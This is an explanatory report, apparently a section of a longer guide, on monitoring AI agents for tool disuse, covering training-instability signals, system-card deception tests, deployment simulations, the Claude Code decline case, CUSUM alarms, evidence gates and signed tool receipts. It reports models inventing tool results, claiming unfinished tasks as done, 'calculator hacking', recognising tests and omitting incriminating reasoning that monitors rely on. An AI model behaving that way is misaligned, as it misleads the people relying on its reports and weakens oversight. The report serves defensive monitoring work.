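Some breakdowns may give a warning before the call count changes. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an engineering post from January, proposes tracking how far training has moved the probability of each token:

r = ln π_θ(a | s) − ln π_ref(a | s)

Here π_θ is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy, *a* is the token and *s* is everything before it. The developer plots the 95th percentile of |r| separately for tokens that follow a tool result and tokens in text-only contexts. It is a warning sign if the percentile keeps growing for the first group but stays flat for the second.

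Tool results contain text that the model would not have written itself, and the reference policy may give low probabilities to the tokens that come next. When a token's probability is low, a small change produces a large ratio of new probability to old. If training raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.54, the ratio is 1.08. The same increase from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 5. The noise in the weight updates grows with the square of the ratio, and that square is about 1.2 in the first case and 25 in the second.

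The change can easily go unnoticed in an average over all tokens. Suppose a tenth of all tokens follow a tool result, and |r| rises from 0.5 to 2 for 6% of those. The average |r| over all tokens rises by less than 0.01, but the 95th percentile of |r| for tokens that follow a tool result rises to 2.

The evidence for the signal is thin. Microsoft says it saw the pattern in large training runs, but it shows data only from a deliberately small experiment with one open-weight model. In that experiment, the 95th percentile grew after tool results while reward, loss and entropy stayed stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the proposed mechanism. The post gives no threshold for stopping a run and no estimate of the signal's false alarm rate.

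The post is also about unstable training, not agents that abandon their tools. The signal might have warned of a breakdown like the one Hao and colleagues saw. But in a quiet decline like Mini-o3's, fewer and fewer tokens follow tool results, so there is less to measure. Microsoft adds that the mechanism matters less when a tool's output has a narrow, fixed format, as a potassium result does.

### Breaking a tool or removing an image

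Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers gave models questions that required web browsing but broke the browsing tool. They also asked questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv set, with every image removed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats both tests for GPT-5.2 and splits the image questions by how strictly the prompt dictated the form of the answer. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI counted as deceptive. The scoring may have changed between the two cards, so comparisons within rows are safer.

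| Models compared | Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | Broken browser | 61% | 11% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Broken browser | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5 did much better than o3, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement may not extend to failures that this training didn't cover.

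GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when images were missing. OpenAI attributes part of this to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which prevent the model from reporting a missing image. But its failure rate also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient rules, so strict instructions can't be the whole explanation. In real traffic, the share of responses that OpenAI's monitor judged deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem with images.

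These tests show whether a model admits that evidence is missing, but not whether it uses available evidence. An agent that never calls its browser never sees the error, so the evaluator should record the calls as well as the answers. To test the hospital agent, the evaluator could disable the laboratory search for some fictional patients. A safe agent would try the search, report the failure and place no order. An agent that orders 30 mEq without trying the search has stopped using the tool. One that gets an error and orders anyway still calls the tool but ignores the error.

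Models can often recognise a test, and might use their tools more carefully when they do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled 5.1% of the researchers' simulations of real use as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

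### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method behind that simulation, which has five steps:

1. The developer samples recent conversations with the released model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and discards the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
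3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and counts the cases. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

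Williams and colleagues concluded after GPT-5.1's release that the audit would have revealed the model's calculator hacking beforehand. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the period they studied. The result is encouraging, but one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about what else the audit could find.

To use this method on the hospital agent, a developer would need many prefixes that end before anyone has looked up the potassium level, so that the candidate still has a reason to look it up.

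Uses of this method have so far also excluded much of the data relevant to cameras. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation that excluded all conversations with images or other media. Neither simulation could have detected a model that ignores the images users upload.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

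Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows four of them, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Presenting facts as true despite contrary reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
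| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled. Rarity doesn't explain the error, because OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, and even the forecast rate was more than three times that.

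The researchers finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a pilot, run before release, that also covered calculator hacking. OpenAI took the results as a sign that very large increases in misbehaviour were unlikely.

Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across several GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a forecast that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would continue. A developer most needs to know about large changes, and the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

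A forecast can go wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the environment. They then compared this simulation with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to see the effect of the change in conversations.

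The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected this.

A developer can look for this problem before release by simulating both the candidate and the released model on past conversations. The released model's simulated rate of each behaviour should match its known rate in real traffic. When OpenAI checked this for GPT-5.5, the median difference was 1.2-fold. It then compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 with the simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's real traffic, so that errors common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. These tests covered disallowed content, not tool use. The comparison fails if the simulation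 almost completely suppresses a behaviour, because both models will appear free of it.

### Making simulated tools more realistic

A simulated agent also needs responses from its tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model write them. They tested this approach on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent, all chosen because the full state of the code was available.

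The simulating model could see the original conversation, so a repeated call could get the same result as before, including any temporary failure. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the conversation and search a database of past calls and responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, which is about what guessing would produce. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. But these were coding tasks, so the results don't show that a new forecast of calculator hacking in ChatGPT would be accurate.

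OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may reflect weaker detection. Counting tool calls avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on what the model writes in its reasoning.

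The realism of the test tools matters more when the agent still calls them than when it has stopped, because a missing call is visible whatever the tool would have returned. For the hospital agent, a frozen copy of the records would be better than a language model that invents plausible potassium levels, because the evaluator could check each order against a known value.

### How many replies to test

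If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of replies, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* independent replies is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

which is close to 3/r when r is small. At the observed rate of calculator hacking, 35.2 per 100,000, this comes to about 8,500 replies. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, it is about 176,000.

Both figures are for a detector that never misses a case. OpenAI estimates that its monitor for deception in GPT-5's reasoning catches 84% of cases. If a detector of calculator hacking caught the same share, the figures would rise to about 10,100 and 210,000 replies. The number actually needed is higher still, because replies from the same user or conversation tend to resemble one another. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would also produce about 100 false alarms for every 35 real cases at the observed rate.

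An audit may need more than one case to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit would reliably find anything that appears at least ten times. A developer would need about 45,000 replies at the observed rate, or 924,000 at the forecast rate, for a 95% chance of at least ten cases. Showing that a known behaviour has become more common also takes a larger sample. A developer would need about 62,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

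But a larger sample doesn't correct an unrealistic simulation. Suppose a developer had planned for GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 and tested about 27,000 replies. If the true rate in the simulation was 1.7 per 100,000, the developer would have had only about a 37% chance of seeing even one case. Testing millions of replies would have measured the simulation's rate more precisely, but that rate would still have been far below the real one of 35.2 per 100,000.

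When an agent has a known job, the developer can test far less by sampling only tasks that need the tool. If the hospital agent skips the laboratory search on one potassium task in 100, testing about 300 potassium tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one skip. If only one request in 1,000 concerns potassium, a random sample of all the agent's traffic would need about 300,000 requests to give the same chance.

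## How can it be detected in a deployed agent?

An operator can detect a fall in tool use by recording whether the agent calls the tool on each task that needs it, then running a statistical test on the record. The test can detect a near-total collapse within about a dozen tasks, but it takes nearly 200 to detect a fall from 90% to 80% of those tasks. The test can't identify the cause of the change, and it can't detect an agent that keeps calling the tool but ignores the results.

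### What to log

The operator needs one record per task, including tasks on which the agent called no tools, because a skipped call leaves no entry in a log of tool calls.

| Field | Example for the hospital agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Potassium replacement | Tasks that need a lookup get their own rate |
| Available tools | Laboratory search and eight other functions | The agent can't call a search that the software never offered |
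| Calls | Potassium search for this patient | A search on the wrong patient doesn't count |
| Errors | Timeout | A failed call is different from a missing one |
| Returned values | 2.8 mEq/L, with the time of the sample | The operator can compare the value with the order |
| Final action | Order for 70 mEq | Skipping a lookup matters most when an action follows |
| Versions | Model, prompt, harness and tools | A fall in the rate can be matched to a release |

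The operator should also keep the model's raw output for at least a sample of tasks, to catch calls that the harness missed.

Tools need version records too, because they can change while the agent stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to a set of agent tools over 77 days and found seven whose responses drifted. That count excludes three other tools whose responses changed, one of them only because of a change on the computer doing the measuring.

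An operator may not need the model's token probabilities to detect failures, which helps when the model's interface hides them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, removed these probabilities from the records of four sets of agent runs, and the main monitor separated failed runs from healthy ones just as well. Structured tool results mattered more than the probabilities.

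For a camera, the log can show whether each picture arrived and was recent, which would expose a frozen image. It can't show whether the policy used the picture, but the operator can track indirect signs, such as longer routes like those taken by Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent.

### Why the rate must be split by task

Suppose the hospital agent calls a tool on 95% of lookup tasks and on 10% of ordinary chat. If 80% of its traffic is lookups, the overall tool-use rate is

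0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%

If lookups then shrink to 60% of traffic, the overall rate is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 10% = 61%

The rate has dropped by 17 points although the agent behaves exactly as before.

A change in traffic can also hide a real decline. If the agent starts making calls on only 80% of lookup tasks while lookups grow to 97% of traffic, the overall rate is still about 78%. An operator who wants a single number can use fixed weights, counting lookups as 80% and chat as 20% whatever the actual traffic. That number would stay at 78% in the first case and fall to 66% in the second.

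The monitoring software has to classify each task by the request, not by what the agent did. If it labels a task as a lookup only when the agent looks something up, the tool-use rate on lookup tasks will always be 100%.

### A test for a falling rate

Suppose 10% of potassium requests already include a recent result, so the agent normally searches on 90% of them. The operator wants to know soon if the search rate falls to 80%. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, combines evidence across days, whereas checking each day's rate separately is simpler but ignores the evidence from previous days. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, which scores each observation by how much more likely it is under the changed rate than under the normal rate.

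A missing call is twice as likely at the lower rate (20% compared with 10%), so it adds

ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

A call is slightly less likely at the lower rate, so it adds a small negative amount:

ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.118

The running sum W after each decision is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score of decision n), starting from W₀ = 0

and the test raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen threshold. If the agent makes a call, skips one, makes one, and then skips two, the sum goes from 0 to 0.69, 0.58, 1.27 and 1.96.

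The sum never goes below zero because a long good record would otherwise delay the alarm. At the normal rate, the scores average about −0.037 per decision. Without the floor, the sum would be about −367 after 10,000 decisions, and the agent would have to behave badly for more than 8,000 decisions to bring it back to zero.

The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm. A sum of 8 means that some recent run of decisions is e⁸, or about 2,980, times as probable at the 80% rate as at the 90% rate. If the true rate is still 90%, the chance that a sum started at a given decision ever reaches 8 is at most 1 in 2,980. The mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least about 2,980 decisions.

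To estimate how quickly the test detects a real fall, divide the threshold by the average score after the change. At a rate of 80%, the average is

0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044

so an alarm takes about 8/0.044, or 180 decisions. If the rate collapses to 2%, as Mini-o3's did, the average score is 0.98 × 0.693 − 0.02 × 0.118, or about 0.677, and an alarm takes about 12 decisions.

At 60 potassium requests a day, 180 decisions take three days. In that time the agent would skip about 36 searches, half of which it would normally have made. A chart can limit how long this continues, but protecting those patients requires checking each order before it goes through.

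Other tests can't detect the change much faster than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the classical limit on detection speed. To keep false alarms rare, a test needs a certain amount of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation supplies only so much on average. CUSUM reaches this limit as the permitted false-alarm rate becomes very small. To get a much faster alarm, the operator has to accept more false ones or record something more informative than whether a call happened.

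There is some room to lower the threshold here, because 2,980 decisions is a cautious minimum for the mean time to a false alarm. A closer approximation puts the mean above 100,000 decisions. With a threshold of 5, the mean would be roughly 5,000 decisions, and the test would detect the fall to 80% after about 110.

If the agent should search on practically every task, the same method gives a much stricter test. When the test is set to detect a fall in the search rate from 99.9% to 99%, each missing call adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. With a threshold of 8, four missing calls raise an alarm if there are no more than about 130 successful calls between the first and the last.

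Splitting traffic by task type means running many of these tests at once, which multiplies the false alarms. With 20 tests, the operator can compensate by adding ln 20, or about 3, to each threshold. Each test would then need about 67 more decisions to detect the fall to 80%.

### When decisions are not independent

These calculations assume that decisions are independent, so one skipped call doesn't make the next more likely. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that interactions with a deployed model are rarely independent, because each one can depend on earlier messages, tool results and user reactions.

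Dependence between decisions can greatly raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose potassium requests come in groups of four from the same conversation, and the agent either searches on all four or on none. A skipped group adds 2.77 to the sum, so three skipped groups in a row raise an alarm. The threshold of 8 then gives only as much protection as a threshold of 2 would with independent decisions, and the mean time to a false alarm drops from over 100,000 decisions to around 1,000.

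The simplest remedy is to count one randomly chosen decision per conversation. Another is to replay the test on several months of normal logs and set the threshold based on how high the sum rises, which accounts for any dependence in those logs.

The operator also has to know the normal rate fairly well. The scores for a fall from 90% to 80% average zero at a call rate of about 85.5%. If the agent's normal rate is 85% rather than 90%, the sum will drift upwards and eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. With a sample of 1,000 independent decisions, the operator can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough here. *E-detectors* (2022) develops tests that don't need an exact model of normal behaviour, including one for yes-or-no data like these.

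### Claude Code in early 2026

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, filed GitHub issue 42796 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. TechRadar reported her claim that the agent had become less effective since about February and could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the analysis behind the issue, covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from one user's logs. The user, Ben Vanik, had Claude write the report. Claude Code can read a file before editing it, so the report measures reads per edit and counts edits to files the agent hadn't recently read.

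| Period (2026) | Reads per edit | Reads, share of all calls | Edits, share of all calls | Edits without a recent read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

Reads per edit fell by 70%, but this exaggerates how far the agent stopped reading. The share of calls that were reads fell by a third, while the share that were edits more than doubled. The last column is better evidence, because it connects each edit to the reading that should have come before it. It also suits a CUSUM test. With 24.2% of edits lacking a recent read, the test derived above would have raised an alarm after about 100 edits, if edits were independent. (They aren't, since many come from the same session.)

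Ordinary benchmarks didn't show the problem as clearly. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary on the case, a public tracker that tested Claude Code daily still rated it normal around the time Laurenzo filed the issue.

Laurenzo's issue and Vanik's report blamed a reduction in the model's *thinking*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The text of this reasoning disappeared from the logs in early March, but the report estimated that its typical length had already dropped by about two thirds in late February. The estimate was based on a field whose length closely tracks that of the reasoning.

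Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed the first part, writing on Hacker News as bcherny that the March change only hid the reasoning from users and did not reduce it. He acknowledged two other changes that could have affected the amount of reasoning. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the model began setting its own thinking time. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. Cherny suggested raising the setting, but *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Laurenzo said her team had already used the maximum and it hadn't helped.

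Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three product changes:

1. On March 4 (a day later than Cherny's date), the default reasoning effort went from high to medium. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
2. On March 26, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour began clearing it on every later turn. The agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
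3. On April 16, a new instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, usually, no more than 100 in its final reply. Anthropic removed it on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic states that its API, which developers use to call the models directly, was unaffected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the harness was at fault, not the models.

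These changes can't explain most of the fall in Vanik's logs. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, over two weeks before the first change. The second change came a week before the logs end, and the third came after that.

Other things also changed in February and March. Opus 4.6 was released in the middle of the period that the report treats as normal, so the model may have changed for this user. Vanik's work changed too. He had been running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and he moved to running between five and ten or more across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the third, so the comparison may be between different kinds of work, as with the change in traffic from lookups to chat. Users also pointed to Claude Code delegating tasks to a cheaper model (InfoQ,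 2026). If that model reads files for the main agent, the main agent could make fewer reads per edit without having less information.

The report doesn't break its figures down by model version or kind of task, so it can't separate these possibilities. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but only weak evidence of why. They aren't evidence of tool-use collapse through training, because nobody compared the weights from before and after training under the same software.

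Anthropic's own investigation had similar difficulties. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same trouble with early complaints about a different set of bugs. An executive quoted by LeadDev noted that Anthropic's account of the newer problems came about seven weeks after the first change. Separate rates for each version and effort setting might have shortened that delay.

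### Automatic drift monitors

Vanik's logs come from real work with a deployed agent, whereas research on automatic monitors mostly relies on test runs or simulations. That research gives more reason to be careful about baselines than to trust any particular monitor.

Dubey tested monitors on 2,823 runs in which live agents used real tools, many with deliberately introduced faults. The monitors learn what healthy runs look like and use CUSUM to add up departures from that pattern within a single run, whereas the test above adds up evidence across many tasks. The main monitor detected between 48% and 100% of cases in which agents repeated themselves, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

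The introduced faults didn't include skipped tool calls, so the results provide little direct evidence about disuse. Among failures that arose naturally, the monitors caught only one of three invented results. A few lines of code that checked for runs ending with an empty reply or an unfinished tool call caught all seven cases in which the agent had quietly given up. For a fault as specific as a missing laboratory search, counting searches is probably also better than using a general measure of unusual behaviour.

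A monitor calibrated on one model may be useless on another. When Dubey moved the main monitor from a Qwen model to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on the Llama model's healthy runs, the ranking figure rose to 89%.

Recalibrating after every release can instead hide a fault that the new version already has. If the new version of the hospital agent has stopped searching for potassium levels, a monitor that learns from the agent's first thousand tasks will treat that as normal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in long conversations, where performance began to decline at the first turn, leaving no healthy period to learn from. Even after the researchers removed this background decline,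 CUSUM rules developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms on 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations.

Continuously updated baselines can miss slow changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) charted the collective behaviour of five simulated agents that learned from one another. A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. With a range fixed at the start, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned legitimately. With a range based on the last 200 steps, it avoided most of these and detected an agent that turned harmful over 10 steps. But when the agent took 800 steps to turn harmful, the range shifted with its behaviour and the chart largely missed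 the change.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. It is less of a problem for required lookups, because an agent cannot legitimately learn to do without them. The operator can therefore keep the same baseline across model releases and change it only when the hospital's procedure changes. For optional tools, such as a zoom function, it is harder to decide when to change the baseline.

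Another approach combines many signs of drift into one score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that covers 12 aspects of behaviour, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Tool use accounts for 25% of the total. The index is computed over windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

With those weights, the index can fail to detect that an agent has stopped using its tools. If all three tool-use measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold. Other measures would probably change a little too, but an operator shouldn't rely on that. Rath reports that task success is 42% lower in drifting systems. However, all the results come from simulated workflows, so they don't show how often deployed agents drift or whether the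 index would detect it.

To detect decorative calls, the operator has to run substitution tests on a sample of real traffic, away from the live system. Each test gives a yes-or-no result for whether the order followed the altered value, so the operator can apply the same CUSUM test to the results. At 20 tests a day, it would take about nine days to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of orders that follow the value.

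## How can an uninformed decision be stopped before it takes effect?

An operator can stop an uninformed decision with an *evidence gate*, which is software outside the agent that blocks a proposed action until the required reading or result is on record. Tests on simulated and software tasks suggest that such gates can prevent many unsupported actions. They also block some correct ones, and they can't make an agent use the evidence it has fetched.

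A statistical alarm comes too late to stop a dangerous action. Even if the hospital agent almost stops searching, the CUSUM test needs about 12 decisions to raise an alarm, and by then the pharmacy has those orders. A gate checks each order before it is sent, so it can stop the first bad one. The operator still needs the alarm to find out that the agent has changed, and the log should record what the agent proposed before the gate intervened, because the corrected orders would hide the decline.

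### A gate for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital agent proposes 70 mEq of potassium for a patient. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the gate looks up the tool results on record and makes five checks:

1. The result belongs to the patient named in the order.
2. It is a blood potassium level, and not a sodium level or a urine test.
3. The sample is recent enough, say less than four hours old, and the patient has had no potassium since.
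4. The search succeeded and returned a usable number. A success status with a placeholder for the value doesn't count.
5. The dose matches the value under the hospital's dosing rule, which gives 70 mEq at 2.8 mEq/L.

The gate reads the value from the tool's record rather than from the agent's account of it. The next step depends on which check fails.

| What the record shows | What the gate does |
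|---|---|
| No potassium search | Blocks the order and tells the agent to search |
| A result for another patient | Blocks the order and tells the agent to search for the right patient |
| A timeout | Allows one more search, then refers the case to a clinician |
| A sample from yesterday | Refers the case to a clinician, who can request a new blood test |
| A level of 2.8 and an order for 30 mEq | Returns the order for correction once, then refers it |
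| A level of 2.8 and an order for 70 mEq | Lets the order proceed |

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents that click, type and send messages. Each kind of action has a list of three or four facts that separate verifiers must confirm. The gate allows the action if the verifiers confirm every fact, and blocks it if the evidence contradicts the action or lacks a required source. If the evidence is merely incomplete, the gate can request more, but only when the action is reversible. A dose of potassium can't be reversed, so a missing reading has to block the order.

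A blocked agent also needs a way to continue. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes software that lets agents operating graphical interfaces gather missing evidence or update evidence that is out of date. If a tool keeps failing without producing anything new, the software steers the agent to a different one.

The patient's record can change between the search and the order. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore ties each permission to a digest, a short code computed from the data the permission depends on. If a nurse gives potassium in the meantime and records it, the digest changes and the agent has to check again. The software also logs each action before attempting it, then marks it successful, failed or unknown. The "unknown" label matters when an order times out, because the pharmacy may have received it and an automatic retry could double the dose.

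### When earlier observations support an action

Lin and colleagues give a general definition of what a gate like this should enforce. If R(a) is the list of facts required for action *a*, then

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

A fact is established only if the task description or an earlier tool result shows that it currently holds for the right person or record. It isn't enough for the fact to be true. Similarly, an agent that decides not to act, such as by declining to order potassium, must first have done the lookups that justify that decision.

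The researchers ran their ten configurations of model and harness on 656 simulated cases, 98 of them in healthcare. On tasks that called for one action, between 37.0% and 66.9% of the agents that acted did so before establishing everything required. These tasks needed six or seven lookups on average, so some of these agents may have missed only one. When agents gathered all the evidence before acting, they completed the task at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations and 83% in the other. Most of the problems therefore arose before the action, when a gate can help.

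The agents often fail even though they seem able to recognise a justified action. In three configurations, Lin and colleagues gave the model all the evidence and a valid proposed action, and it correctly approved the action in 95% to 99% of 100 cases. When the same models had to gather the evidence and act on their own, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of those cases. Part of this gap comes from having to construct the action, since the gap was much smaller in most configurations when the researchers supplied a proposed action whether or not the models had to gather the evidence.

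In another experiment, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three agents still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 attempts where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though perhaps to look up something else. A gate that only checked whether the agent had called the right tool would have let nearly all of these actions through.

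Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made little difference. Two of them acted in 21 cases instead of 23, and the third acted in 20 with or without the warning. This is a good reason to put the check outside the model.

Lin and colleagues' program applies their definition after each attempt is over, using requirements that people wrote for each case. Human reviewers audited 300 of its judgements and disagreed with 3 of the 150 acceptances and 2 of the 150 rejections. The program also rejected all 50 test cases in which the evidence was out of date or about the wrong thing. An earlier version rejected four valid attempts because it mishandled dates. If it had been checking actions before they took effect, it would have wrongly blocked all four.

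### Making an agent read before it answers

*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) tests a much simpler gate that runs while the agent is working. The agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia-style passages. A search returns short extracts from five passages, and the agent can then open any of them in full. If the agent tries to answer before opening a passage, the gate rejects the answer and returns an instruction to read.

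The results for the model GPT-5 mini come from 1,000 questions per set at minimal reasoning effort and 100 at medium effort.

| Question set | Minimal effort, no gate | Minimal effort, with gate | Change from the gate at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 0.0 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | −7.0 points |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | −4.0 points |

The gate helped most where the agent had often skipped reading. At medium effort, the agent already read more reliably, and the gate mostly added steps. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 15% to 35%, and all eight attempts whose answers the gate spoiled ran out of steps.

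Roh and Han also tried adding the top passage to the agent's context without making the agent open it. This changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets, so the agent seems to have made better use of text it had requested. If the same holds for other agents, the hospital gate should send the agent back to look up the potassium level instead of adding it to the context.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

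If the agent can write to the record that a gate checks, the gate can't be trusted, because the agent could invent a result. A *tool receipt* prevents this because the software that runs the tool signs the record with a secret key the model can't access.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system that issues a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some facts extracted from the output, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the input and output. The signature is a code computed from these hashes and other fields with a secret key, so altering a signed field without the key invalidates the signature. If the agent cites a search that never ran, there is no matching receipt. If it reports a level of 3.2 when the receipt records 2.8, the software detects the difference.

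The published signature formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts. A careful operator would keep the original output, check it against its signed hash and extract the facts again.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic replies, of which 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an inserted error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
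| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their detection rates, which is about 87%. The system flagged 4% of the clean replies, which would mean two or three false alarms a day at 60 potassium requests daily. The checks took about 12 milliseconds per reply. Real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones, so the system could catch a smaller share of them.

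*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and its tools, which makes the key harder to steal. The program records whether each call succeeded, failed, was invalid or ended in a crash. Other software then checks the agent's reply for claims that no successful call supports. In 60 attempts with live tool servers, this check caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate ones. With that many false alarms, it is better suited to choosing replies for review than to blocking them automatically.

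Both systems check what an agent reports after a call, which is too late if the agent has already placed the order. The gate must therefore require a valid receipt for the potassium search before it lets the order through. The agent must also have no other route to the pharmacy system, such as a command line that bypasses the gate.

### A monitor for silent tool failures

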